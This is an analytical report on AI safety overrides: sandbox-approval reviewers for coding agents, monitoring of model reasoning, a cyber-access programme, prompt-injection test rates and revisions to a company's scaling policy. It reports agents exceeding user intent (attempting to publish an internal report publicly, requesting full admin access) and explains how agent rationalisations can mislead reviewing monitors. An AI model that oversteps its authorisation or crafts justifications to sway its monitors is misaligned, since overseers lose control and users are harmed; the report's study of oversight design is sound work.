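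OpenAI now requires monitoring of the model's reasoning in all training and evaluations where a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. Technical controls prevent OpenAI's high-risk tests from reaching the internet, apart from a restricted service that supplies stored content. OpenAI lets other research use that service, including to fetch live pages, only case by case. A written justification cannot override the rule for high-risk tests, which resembles the launch rules that the National Research Council wanted nobody at NASA to be able to waive.

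For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. In June, staff let the run continue because they saw no need to stop it, whereas the new rule makes stopping the default. I think this is the best designed of the three requirements because it applies when the decision is made, accepts only one reason for continuing, and lets someone check later whether that reason was true.

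Its weakness is that a tired responder can easily dismiss a real alert as a "false positive" in the middle of the night. Anthropic has had a similar problem with automated monitors that flag faulty training environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise. Human reviewers sometimes dismissed the flags as false positives, so some flawed environments stayed in use longer. The company is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. OpenAI could guard against this by having someone outside the response team re-examine a sample of dismissed alerts, as New York's court monitor does with approved stops.

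OpenAI is also clarifying who may pause an activity and who may approve restarting it, and is working on software that ends a test if nobody responds to an alert. It would be worth requiring that someone other than the person who wants the results approve the restart.

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the incident. On 1 October, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its evaluation work, having tightened internet access, introduced live monitoring and reassessed how it designs tests. Later that month, AISI (2026) wrote that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected. By that standard, a form that relies on the model's good behaviour (for example, "it has never tried this before") should be rejected.

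A monitor that reads only a model's explanations can be misled as easily as a human reviewer, so it also needs to see what the model did. Anthropic tested new monitors that review a model's reasoning after a run and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to conclude that the environment was simulated and no real harm was possible. Other monitors, which block actions as they happen, caught the behaviour reliably.

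### How a security company gets the classifiers loosened

Some customers use models with almost as few safeguards as the versions testers use. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which it revised in October 2026, gives approved security workers models that block fewer requests. The program has three tiers: Defense Access, Red Team Access and Specialized Access. Individuals can get only Defense Access.

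An organisation applies once, giving details that let Anthropic verify its identity, describing its security work, and attesting that it has the security controls its chosen tier requires. Anthropic then places it at the highest tier the information supports. For Specialized Access, Anthropic reviews every organisation in depth with the US government. It aims to reply within seven business days, not the two mentioned in the first section.

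The usage policy still applies to approved customers, and the classifiers can still block activity outside their tier. Anthropic may later review, narrow or withdraw their access.

Anthropic says it may refuse an organisation if its main business is not defensive security, if its identity cannot be confirmed, or if a government could compel it to hand over access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. The description of the work is relevant to some of these concerns, but Anthropic can check a company's location, ownership and customers elsewhere.

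Customers who want to use the model on their own clients' systems must apply separately for each service. They must explain how the service runs, who operates the model and what the clients receive. They also confirm six security commitments and name a company officer who signs off. This application is much closer to a good override form than the general one is, because it covers one use and a named person signs off on it. Anthropic is not yet reviewing applications for products that clients would operate themselves.

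The explanations required for OpenAI's Daybreak and on Microsoft's content-filter form, both described in the first section, differ from Anthropic's mainly in what they cover. Anthropic's covers a whole organisation's security work, Daybreak's covers an applicant's professional use, and Microsoft's covers a particular use case.

Microsoft requires approval only for the largest changes, which should reduce the number of forms and give reviewers more time for the serious requests. But nobody has to explain a smaller loosening, so the approach depends on the weakest setting available without approval being safe enough.

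### What the description of the work adds

| Check | Whom it can catch | Who can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the work | Applicants whose stated work is outside the programme | Anyone willing to lie |
| Identity check | People using a false name or an invented company | A dishonest employee of a real company |
| Required security controls | Outsiders trying to steal a customer's access | People who already have access |
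| Data retention and monitoring | Users whose requests look harmful | Users whose misuse looks like ordinary security work |

A criminal group could apply as a security company and say that it tests its own software for weaknesses. An honest company would write the same sentence, so a reviewer could not tell them apart from the text alone, though the identity check might expose the group. An employee of the honest company could also use the model to attack a former employer. The company's description and identity would both be genuine, so only monitoring would be likely to catch the employee. Once someone notices the misuse, narrowing or withdrawing access can limit the damage.

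Anthropic seems to rely more on monitoring than on the description. By default, the programme requires that humans can review automated safety flags. Amazon's Bedrock, a cloud service through which some customers use Claude, does not yet support this, so most Bedrock customers cannot join through it, however good their reasons. Anthropic makes an exception for certain organisations that it has already exempted from data retention. If one of them misuses the model, Anthropic will have much less of a record to examine, so it has to rely more on the identity check and the security controls for these organisations.

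The description is still useful to whoever monitors the customer's requests. Hacking-related requests are normal in a programme for security workers, so a reviewer needs to know which ones to expect from this customer. If a company has said that it checks only its own code and then begins to probe other people's systems, the mismatch is a reason to investigate. A company that has written only "security research" can do almost anything without contradicting its description, so Anthropic should send vague descriptions back even when it has no doubts about the applicant.

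The person who writes the description may never use the model, because an administrator applies for the whole organisation and then gives colleagues access. An engineer who uses the model on a network six months later has not had to write anything and may never have seen the description. The form therefore cannot make the engineer stop and think, and the only accountability the engineer feels comes from the employer and from knowing that Anthropic monitors use. Daybreak at least needs to be on for each request, although turning it on does not require a new reason.

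Asking for a reason with every request would be a mistake. Security workers might send hundreds of requests a day, and their reasons would soon become as perfunctory as the comments doctors type beside drug warnings. Asking for one sentence at the start of each project is probably a better compromise. The sentence would name the system the engineer plans to test and say who gave permission, and both the employer and Anthropic could compare it with what the engineer does.

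### Approvals that outlast the model

Anthropic can narrow or withdraw a customer's access at any time, but its help page lists no expiry date for approvals. Organisations already in the programme do not have to apply again, and each tier covers "new models moving forward" as well as the current ones. An approval can therefore become a standing exception like NASA's waivers. A description that justified access to one model could carry over to a much more capable one. AISI came to rely on an outdated judgement about internet access in roughly this way.

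Specialized Access may have stricter rules. Anthropic says that members of an earlier scheme, Project Glasswing, do not need reapproval for "current models", so it could still require reapproval for later ones. It would be sensible to ask customers in every tier to confirm or update their description whenever a substantially more capable model joins the programme. Most could do this in a few minutes, and those who no longer need the access would have a chance to give it up.

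Anthropic already uses short expiry dates elsewhere in the programme. Defense Access customers must stop using API keys (the codes that let software connect to the model) by 15 December 2026, and until then their keys expire every seven days. An expired key stops working even if everyone has forgotten about it, whereas withdrawing an approval depends on someone remembering to do it.

The programme's page does not report how many organisations have applied, how many Anthropic has refused, or how often it has found misuse among those it approved, so outsiders cannot tell whether the description screens out anyone who would pass the identity check. A refusal rate alone would not settle this, because people who expect a refusal may never apply. Anthropic would give outsiders more information by publishing how often customers' use departed from their descriptions and what it did about it.

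## Coding agents that write their own reasons for leaving the sandbox

A security worker who had to justify every request to a model would soon type the same phrase each time. A coding agent, an AI program that writes and runs code for its user, can write a new reason that fits each request within seconds. OpenAI's agent, Codex, writes one when it asks to run a command outside its sandbox. Anthropic instead removes the explanations its agent, Claude Code, writes before an automated reviewer decides.

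Requiring a written reason deters careless people partly because writing is tedious and a bad reason is embarrassing. Neither deters an agent, which can write equally fluent reasons for sound and reckless commands with almost no effort, and has no job to lose if a reason turns out to be wrong. The user does have something to lose, but didn't write the reason and may not read it.

### How Codex asks for permission

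By default, Codex runs without network access and can change files only in the user's current project, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. A request to exceed these limits usually takes four steps.

1. The agent needs something that the sandbox blocks, such as downloading a library.
2. It submits the command with a request for wider permissions and a justification, which OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.3-Codex* defines as a "1-sentence explanation of why we want to run this command".
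3. Codex pauses and puts the request to the user. If the user has switched on a feature called Auto-review, the request goes to a second model instead.
4. After an approval, the command runs outside the sandbox. After a refusal by the second model, the agent receives that model's reasons and an instruction to find a safer way or ask the user.

The justification is closer to a custom than a requirement. The form in OpenAI's guide requires only the command, and OpenAI's *Codex App Server* lists the reason for a request as optional. A company could require a reason by adding a hook, its own script that automatically approves or refuses requests. But according to OpenAI's *Hooks*, not every tool supplies a description, so a script that required one would also block some harmless requests.

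OpenAI has also encouraged the agent to ask for approval. An earlier version of the agent's instructions, found in a copy of a code change titled *refactoring with_escalated_permissions to use SandboxPermissions instead*, told it to consider alternatives that need no approval, but to request approval whenever the sandbox blocked an important command and not to let the sandbox deter it from the user's task. This makes sense for a product whose users want the work finished. The justification box was therefore never meant to discourage requests, which is probably how the antibiotic prompt had most of its effect.

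The form in OpenAI's guide lists the command first and the justification last, so an agent that fills in the fields in order has already chosen the command when it explains it. In the 1989 experiment on accountability, people who wrote after committing themselves to a position mostly defended it. Models may not behave like those participants, but OpenAI could easily test this by moving the justification field to the top and counting how often the agent chooses a safer command.

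The user can approve a command once, approve it for the whole session, or accept a rule that lets similar commands run without further approval. The agent's justification for one command can therefore support a standing exception. For example, "needs network access to install the test library" may be true of the current command, but it is a poor reason to allow every later command that starts with the same words as that command.

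These standing rules can include their own written reason, though OpenAI doesn't require one. OpenAI (2026) published two of the rules it uses internally, and the reason for one is "Allows read-only GitHub PR inspection via gh CLI." A reader can see from this why the rule is low-risk, but it mostly repeats what the rule does, like the reason given by people at the copying machine that they had to make copies.

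A reason is also useless to someone who cannot see the command it justifies. In *Approval only showing start of command*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user reported that the approval prompt showed only the beginning of a longer command. OpenAI's automated support agent called this a known limitation. One complaint is weak evidence, and OpenAI may have fixed the problem since, but any company designing an approval screen should make sure it fits the whole command before working on the explanation.

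### People who approve almost everything

Approval fatigue is the tendency to stop paying attention after too many requests for permission, much as doctors stop reading drug warnings. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of the agent's permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans it presented for approval.

The 97% does not prove that users were careless, because most prompts concern routine commands that deserve approval. The plans are not a clean comparison either, since people reject plans for many reasons besides safety, such as disliking the design. Still, the same users were clearly willing to say no when they cared about the question and their answer could change the work. A company could therefore have the agent list in its plan each time it expects to leave the sandbox and why. The user could then read the reasons together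 and refuse any of them before the work begins.

Anthropic also ran a more direct test, with 1,053 paid professional testers. They worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it caused no harm. Anthropic then ran its automated reviewer, a classifier, on the same commands.

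| Planted dangerous commands | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% and the classifier caught 89%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Having a tester check the commands the classifier missed would have caught only six more out of 1,053.

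Real developers would probably do somewhat better because they would be protecting their own code. A tester in an artificial environment loses nothing by approving a strange command and may assume the researchers have made it safe. Anthropic was also testing its own product, shortly before making it the default. I trust the decline within sessions more than the 13.6%, since the artificial setting was the same for early and late prompts.

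Anthropic's data from real use are consistent with this. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. However, users chose their own mode, and those who approve commands by hand may do so because their work is riskier. The comparison also relies on a model's grading of harm.

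Constant requests for permission lead many people to remove the safeguard. As of June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips permission checks.

OpenAI saw the same behaviour among its own staff. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues found in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (2026) that a sizable minority had allowed every command beginning with "python", which can run nearly any program. One person had permanently approved a command that starts another copy of Codex with no sandbox and no approvals. The friction of approving each command wasted time and also led people to create standing exceptions much broader than the requests that annoyed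 them.

These figures don't show how written reasons affect approval. Anthropic's study recorded whether testers clicked "approve", but did not compare prompts with and without an explanation. An explanation could have helped testers notice that a command made no sense, or reassured them enough to approve it. Reassurance is a real danger, as in the copying machine study, because a developer on the fiftieth prompt of the day probably sees each request as small.

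### Two automated reviewers

Both companies now offer a model that reviews the agent's requests in place of a tired human. Anthropic calls its version auto mode and began making it the default in August 2026. By 12 November, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, so for many users no person sees the agent's request unless something goes wrong.

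| What the reviewing model sees | OpenAI's Auto-review | Anthropic's auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| The user's messages | Yes | Yes |
| The proposed action | Yes | Yes |
| The agent's messages to the user | Yes | No |
| Results of earlier actions | Relevant ones | No |
| The agent's private reasoning | No | No |

OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes the reviewer as another Codex agent with the narrower job of deciding whether a particular action should cross the sandbox boundary. It can look things up before deciding, though it rarely does. Low- and medium-risk actions can go ahead if the policy allows them. High-risk actions need sufficient authorisation from the user, and the reviewer refuses critical-risk ones.

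OpenAI has limited how the agent's justification reaches this reviewer. When a command fails in the sandbox and the agent asks to retry it outside, the reviewer needs to know what went wrong. A note on a March 2026 code change, *guardian initial feedback / tweaks*, says the reviewer should get the system's actual reason for the retry, not the agent's justification in its place. The request can still include the justification, so the reviewer may read it, but as the agent's claim rather than an established fact. A form for human testers could make the same distinction by filling in the current settings automatically and asking the tester only for the explanation.

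In a snapshot of use inside OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues counted 720 requests to leave the sandbox in every 10,000 actions. The reviewer approved 713 and refused seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Users therefore faced three questions instead of 720, and three is few enough to read properly. A written reason would be most useful in those three requests.

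A reviewer that approves 99% of requests resembles the New York supervisors who approved nearly every stop. The approval rate cannot show whether the requests were harmless or the reviewer was lax. OpenAI also reports that the reviewer approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that users had approved themselves. This shows that it seldom blocks requests users would approve, but agreeing with people who click "approve" by habit isn't evidence of good judgement.

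The reviewer's results on invented dangerous cases are more informative. It refused 90.3% of those in which an agent went further than its user wanted. If it did equally well on real requests, and all seven refusals were correct, it would have let through less than one such action in the 10,000. That estimate is optimistic because real cases may be harder to recognise, and it leaves out anything harmful the agent did inside the sandbox.

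### Why Anthropic removes the agent's explanations

Anthropic's classifier receives the user's requests and the action the agent is about to take. The software removes the agent's messages, its descriptions of its own commands and the results of earlier actions before the classifier decides. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that an agent could otherwise persuade the classifier to make a bad decision by rationalising the action. The agent might claim, for instance, that the user had implicitly approved the action earlier.

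Even an agent with no hostile intent can give an honest reason for an unsafe action. In one case at Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. It could have truthfully written that the drive was not working and the report had to be uploaded somewhere. A reviewer who checked only whether that reason was true would have allowed Claude to leak the report.

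Anthropic tested the classifier on 52 dangerous actions from real sessions in which Claude had gone beyond what the employee wanted. The classifier did worse when it also saw the agent's messages and the results of its actions. Anthropic thinks a shorter transcript is easier to read and leaves less room for the agent's framing to influence the decision.

This is the closest either company's published tests come to showing that an agent's explanations make review worse, but the evidence is weak. Anthropic does not say how large the drop was. It added the messages and the results at the same time, so the results alone could have caused the whole decline, for example by surrounding the important command with pages of output. It also used the same 52 cases to tune part of the classifier, and changing the decision in just one of them moves the score by about two percentage points.

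The same uncertainty affects the classifier's headline error rate of 17% on this set. It missed about nine of the 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The set also includes only actions that an employee refused or that someone flagged later. It therefore leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which could well have the most convincing explanations.

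Removing the explanations also removes information the classifier may need. If the agent cancels a job on a shared computer, for example, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up. *A False Average* (2026) found that the command alone revealed misconduct in about 77% of cases, that the agent's written reasoning revealed it in the other 23%, and that framing could sway an AI reviewer. That reasoning is different from a justification addressed to a reviewer, but the findings support using two reviewers, one that sees only actions and another that also reads the reasoning. Anthropic likewise regards its classifier as a complement to monitoring a model's reasoning, not a replacement for it.

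Anthropic commissioned a company called Trajectory Labs to test the two products against prompt injection, in which text planted in a web page or file is meant to hijack an agent. None of 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. With no reviewer, the success rates were 0.09% for the Claude models and 19.03% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so Auto-review stopped roughly 70% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. Because the models themselves differed so much, the test provides little evidence about which design is better or whether a reviewer should read the agent's messages.

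### The user's words as the justification

With the agent's explanations removed, permission has to come from the user. Anthropic instructs the classifier to treat whatever the agent chose on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. A version given only the agent's actions, without the user's messages, missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it also blocked actions users had clearly requested.

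In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but read too much into the user's words and wrongly decided that the user had consented. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to the code), and the agent might overwrite the project's history. The request is real, but it doesn't cover that action. The exclusion for antivirus upgrades had the same fault.

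The agent's words can also be mistaken for the user's. When an agent passes part of a job to a second agent, the second agent receives the instructions where a user's message would normally be, so everything in them seems authorised. Anthropic therefore checks the instructions at the handover, while it is still clear that a model wrote them. An AI company should do the same with its override forms and record whether a person or an agent wrote each request, particularly if agents set up tests for other agents.

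Some improvements came from giving the classifier facts that the software could check. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks attacking auto mode with invented scenarios. In response, Anthropic mainly gave the classifier more information about the agent's surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public and whether it contains unsaved work. The share of attacks the classifier missed fell from 12% to 7%, and the improvement extended to scenarios Anthropic had never seen. An agent could have stated the same facts, but the classifier would have had to trust that they were true.

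In auto mode, no justification is enough to get the most serious actions approved. The classifier is meant never to approve sending secrets or private code outside the organisation, even if the user asks. Users who want to do this must leave auto mode or run the command themselves. OpenAI's approach is slightly more flexible. A user can select a refused action and allow one retry, but the reviewer still checks the request and can refuse it again. The permission covers only that exact action, so it is much narrower than most overrides people grant each other.

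### When a tester asks a model to fill in the form

People can also have a chatbot write their justifications. A tester who needs a filter turned off can paste in the request and get back a polished paragraph that names the safeguard, the sandbox and a plausible risk. There are no good figures on how often people do this with override forms, but the earlier evidence suggests what effect it would have.

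Most of the friction would disappear, along with any benefit from having to recall what the filter is for. Some accountability would remain, because the tester's name is still on the form. But the tester might not have read the paragraph closely, and a reviewer who asks about it could be the first person to think about what it says.

AI drafting would also defeat the test of matching shuffled justifications to their overrides. A model that has the details of the request can write a paragraph that fits no other case, even if the tester gave it no reason for the override. Specific wording used to be modest evidence that a person had thought about the case, but it may now show only that the person gave the model the right file.

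Banning AI drafts would be hard to enforce and probably a mistake. A model can list every setting a test changes more reliably than a hurried tester, and it can help people who write slowly or are working in a second language. The company could let software fill in the facts, then have the tester spend two minutes in person answering a question such as "What would you do if you couldn't turn this off?", since a conversation is still much harder to delegate than a written answer.

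### Checking the reason against the action

A machine-written reason is still useful because someone can compare the stated purpose with what happened. If an agent writes that it needs the network to install a library, and the command also sends a file somewhere, the mismatch is a warning. At Anthropic, a user asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and it tried to use a role with full administrative control. Auto mode caught the difference between the request and the action. A stated purpose gives a reviewer something else to compare with the action.

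This works best if the reviewer judges the action before reading the explanation. The reviewer can then use the explanation to question an action that looked fine, but not to approve one that looked dangerous. A company can easily enforce that order on a reviewing model by running it in two steps. It could also hide the explanation from a human reviewer until they record a first decision, but that would add a click to every request and make sense only for the few that reach a person.

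The stated reason can also limit the permission. If an agent says it needs to install one library, the software could open a connection to the site that supplies it and close the connection afterwards, while keeping the command in the sandbox. An agent that gave a false reason would then receive access of little use for anything except the stated purpose. Codex has a similar experimental feature that lets a request name the extra access a single command needs.

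Investigators also need the record. When a security alert at OpenAI involves Codex, a second AI system examines the user's original request, the agent's actions, the approval decisions and the results. OpenAI's security team then uses that analysis to separate normal behaviour and honest mistakes from real incidents. The agent's one-sentence justification should be included in the file, but investigators should treat it as a claim to test. Trębacz and colleagues caution that a model hiding its intentions could still write a request that looks harmless, so a reassuring justification should never be grounds for closing an investigation.

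Coding agents also let a company measure how a written reason affects a reviewer, which the studies of doctors, police officers and judges could not do cleanly. The company can give the same reviewing model each request twice, once with the agent's justification and once without, and count how many decisions change. People who know the outcome can then judge which decisions were right. Anthropic's test was similar, but it removed the results of earlier actions along with the justification. If justifications cause more wrong approvals than they prevent, the company can keep them in the log but leave them out of the review.

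## Published reasons for weakening a company's AI safety policy

If a company's safety policy forbids releasing a certain kind of model without strong safeguards, the company can release one anyway and explain the exception, or it can rewrite the policy so that it needs no exception. Rewriting the policy is the bigger override because it covers every later model too. When a coding agent leaves its sandbox or a tester switches off a filter, by contrast, the rule still applies to everyone else.

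Since January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to publish a reason for weakening their safety policies. The best-documented change so far came from Anthropic, which in February 2026 dropped a promise to pause if it could not make its models safe enough. Anthropic published a long explanation, although California's rule probably did not require one.

### California's 30-day rule

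The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, requires "large frontier developers" to publish and follow a safety framework, a document describing how they test for catastrophic risks and what they do about them. Large frontier developers are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. If a company makes a "material modification" to its framework, it must publish the new version and "a justification for that modification within 30 days".

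The law does not define "material modification". Companies must describe in the framework how they will update it, including "any criteria that trigger updates", so the company makes the first judgement about which changes need a reason. Removing a promise to pause is surely material. Most changes are more debatable, such as rewording a threshold or shortening the list of people who see a report.

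SB 53 also doesn't specify what a justification must contain or who has to read it. According to an analysis prepared for the California Legislature, the bill sets no particular standards for what companies disclose. Any company could justify any revision by writing "We have updated our framework to reflect what we have learned," and that might well satisfy the law.

Only the state's Attorney General can sue, for up to $1 million per violation depending on severity. That is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold, and far less for the biggest developers. The same maximum applies to a company that breaks its own framework, so a company about to break a promise can avoid a violation by deleting the promise first and explaining the change up to 30 days later. Companies also have a reason to promise little in the first place.

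The deadline lets companies write the reason after making the decision. In laboratory experiments, people in that position mostly defended what they had already done. Requiring companies to publish the reason 30 days before the change would add little work and would give readers a chance to object.

Two other provisions of SB 53 strengthen this rule. One prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, except for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The other protects employees who work on the most serious risks if they report a violation, so an employee who knows the real reason for a change could contradict the published one. Because both provisions make it riskier to publish an invented reason than a vague one, they may encourage companies to be vague.

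### Europe and New York

Companies can voluntarily sign the EU's Code of Practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must attach a changelog to every update of their framework, describing how and why it changed. Because this applies to every update, there is no need to argue about which changes are material. Signatories must also give the EU's AI Office the unredacted text within five business days, though the public may see only a summary.

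The Code also includes a standard that a company cannot remove by editing its own framework. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) quotes a measure under which signatories decide whether to develop, release or use a model based on whether its systemic risks are acceptable. The company still has considerable influence over what counts as acceptable.

New York lawmakers revised their RAISE Act in 2026 to bring it close to California's law. Like that law, the revised act requires companies to publish a framework and a justification for any material changes to it.

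### The promise to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy listed dangerous model capabilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, and matched them to increasingly strict safeguards. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still promised that the company would not train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

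The promise seems to have had some effect. When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0, it said the policy had led it to build better classifiers against chemical and biological weapons. It needed these classifiers to meet its own standard, which it activated in May 2025.

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported in its policy's public change log that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not cross a threshold for automating AI research. The company added that ruling this out was becoming harder and relied on more subjective judgements than it would like. Version 3.0 of the policy took effect two weeks later.

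The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry recommendations are more demanding, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic replaced its general promise to pause with a published roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as public targets and not hard commitments. It also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months on how dangerous it thinks its models are and whether their benefits justify the risk.

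An appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) keeps a narrower version of the pause. The company will delay development and deployment if it has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay lasts until Anthropic can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures and Anthropic needs time to match them.

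### A separate document for the law

Anthropic's framework under SB 53 is separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. The company announced the framework in *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025), two months before version 3.0 of the scaling policy. Anthropic calls the scaling policy voluntary and says it handles legal requirements elsewhere when they go further than the policy or differ from it.

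The 30-day duty applies to the compliance framework, so changing the scaling policy would trigger it only if the same passage also appeared in the framework. Anthropic's own rules require less than the law does. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of implementing the policy, propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company. Anthropic must publish the new version by the day it takes effect and record the differences. It has not promised to give reasons, although it usually does.

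Keeping two documents makes legal sense in a state that fines companies for breaking their own frameworks. But it also lets a company put its most ambitious promises in the document where the law does not require it to justify dropping them. California could close this gap by extending the justification requirement to any published commitment about catastrophic risk, but companies might then publish fewer commitments.

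### Anthropic's argument, premise by premise

The premise that the risk depends on every developer is true of much misuse, because someone whom Claude refuses can try another company's model. It is less true of a model stolen from Anthropic or one that sabotages Anthropic's own research. The premise is therefore a better reason to relax safeguards against misuse than to relax security or internal monitoring, but the old promise to pause covered all three.

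*If one careful developer pauses, the less careful ones set the pace.* The careful developer would also lose some of its ability to do safety research and influence policy. This is a prediction, and it depends on how long the pause lasts and how close the competitors are. Anthropic acknowledges that the situation "has not yet arisen" but thinks it likely enough to prepare for. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay published nine months later by Anthropic's chief executive, concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". A pause by a leading company could therefore also slow its competitors a little, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

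*Some of the stricter safeguards may be impossible for one company to achieve alone.* Anthropic cites a report by RAND, a research organisation, which found that security good enough to stop the most capable states is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. This is the best-supported premise, but the pause was meant for exactly those cases where the company could not achieve a safeguard.

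*A pause would not persuade anyone else.* Anthropic had hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, the evidence would move governments and other companies to act. But its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, and the tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. A long laboratory study didn't settle the question either, partly because stronger models were available by the time such studies ended. Governments had also moved slowly. These problems make a pause less useful as a signal, though it would still stop Anthropic from adding to the risk.

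Even if every premise is true, a smaller change might have been enough. Anthropic could have kept the promise and made an exception for cases where a competitor goes ahead without similar safeguards. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change written from inside the company, says earlier versions already warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments in that situation. The announcement of version 3.0 does not explain why this exception was inadequate, and a reviewer with the power to send the justification back should have asked for that explanation.

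### A promise that competition was supposed to test

The main objection to the change is that a promise to pause matters only when there is competition. A company without rivals loses little by pausing, so it hardly needs to promise. If competition is a good enough reason to drop the promise, the promise would never have bound Anthropic when it mattered.

Its defenders reply that Anthropic never bound itself so tightly. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* says people could easily get the impression that the company was "binding ourselves to the mast", like Ulysses, but that it could always revise the policy and had said so. This is a fair answer to the charge that Anthropic broke its promise, but a weaker one to people who trusted the promise because it looked firm. Amodei writes that many recruits joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice it was known for. A promise to pause is an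 obvious example of such a practice.

Another reply is that changing the policy openly was more honest than weakening it quietly. Anthropic says it could have defined the later safeguards so loosely that it could easily comply, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy. This defence is partly persuasive, because outsiders would have found a quiet change much harder to notice, and the company might have kept claiming credit for a promised pause that could never happen.

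Defenders can also point out that Anthropic remains free to pause and has since done so. Eadicicco (2026) reported on 30 November, in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, that the company had paused the general release of advanced models so that safety and security could keep up. This is evidence that a company can hold back without a prior promise. However, the pause covers general release, whereas the old promise also covered training, and Amodei still considers a pause in development "infeasible and undesirable". A promise matters most when the company would prefer not to keep it, so a pause that Anthropic chose for itself cannot replace one.

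On balance, the objection to the published reason succeeds, because that reason presents competition as a new discovery when the policy had already allowed for it. The old policy was not necessarily better, though. It committed the company to stop unless it met safeguards that were still undefined, which might have led the company to define them leniently when the time came.

### Seven versions in sixteen months

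Smaller changes attract less attention, so they are a better test of routine justifications. The table classifies the main ones from version 2.1 to version 3.4, which was still in force in November 2026, using the reasons in Anthropic's changelog and announcements.

| Version | Change | Direction | Specific reason? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1, March 2025 | New threshold for helping state weapons programmes | Tightened | No |
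| 2.1 | No more promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Loosened | Yes |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Security standard excludes more kinds of insider | Loosened | Yes |
| 3.0, February 2026 | No general promise to pause | Loosened | Yes |
| 3.0 | Regular Risk Reports and public goals | Tightened | Yes |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Research threshold means faster AI progress, not more productive researchers | Unclear | Yes |
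| 3.2, April 2026 | The Trust can request outside reviews and approves reviewers | Tightened | No |
| 3.3, May 2026 | New wording for the threshold on novel chemical and biological weapons | Unclear | No |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Research threshold not met if AI progress is steady or slowing | Unclear, probably loosened | Yes |
| 3.4 | Fewer employees see the full Risk Report | Loosened | Yes |
| 3.4 | Public reports must disclose redactions | Tightened | No |

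Every clear loosening has a specific published reason, while most of the tightenings have none. This is roughly what one would want, since people need little persuading to accept a stricter rule. The boilerplate test, which flagged many explanations from doctors and police officers, would therefore flag almost none of these reasons.

In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic narrowed the standard for protecting its models against theft, so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders or insiders compromised by a state. Anthropic explained that the weapons risk at this level came from large numbers of people getting an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a trick that gets past the safeguards) than through theft. That reason is specific enough for readers to check and dispute, but it does not address why the change took effect in the same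 month that Anthropic first activated the standard.

Anthropic had earlier relaxed a deadline after missing it. In October 2024, it disclosed that it had finished a round of safety tests three days after its three-month deadline, and its new policy extended the interval to six months. The delay was trivial, and the reason for the extension, that rushing makes tests worse, is sensible. But a company that extends every deadline it misses will always look compliant, so it is useful to compare each change with the company's recent difficulties.

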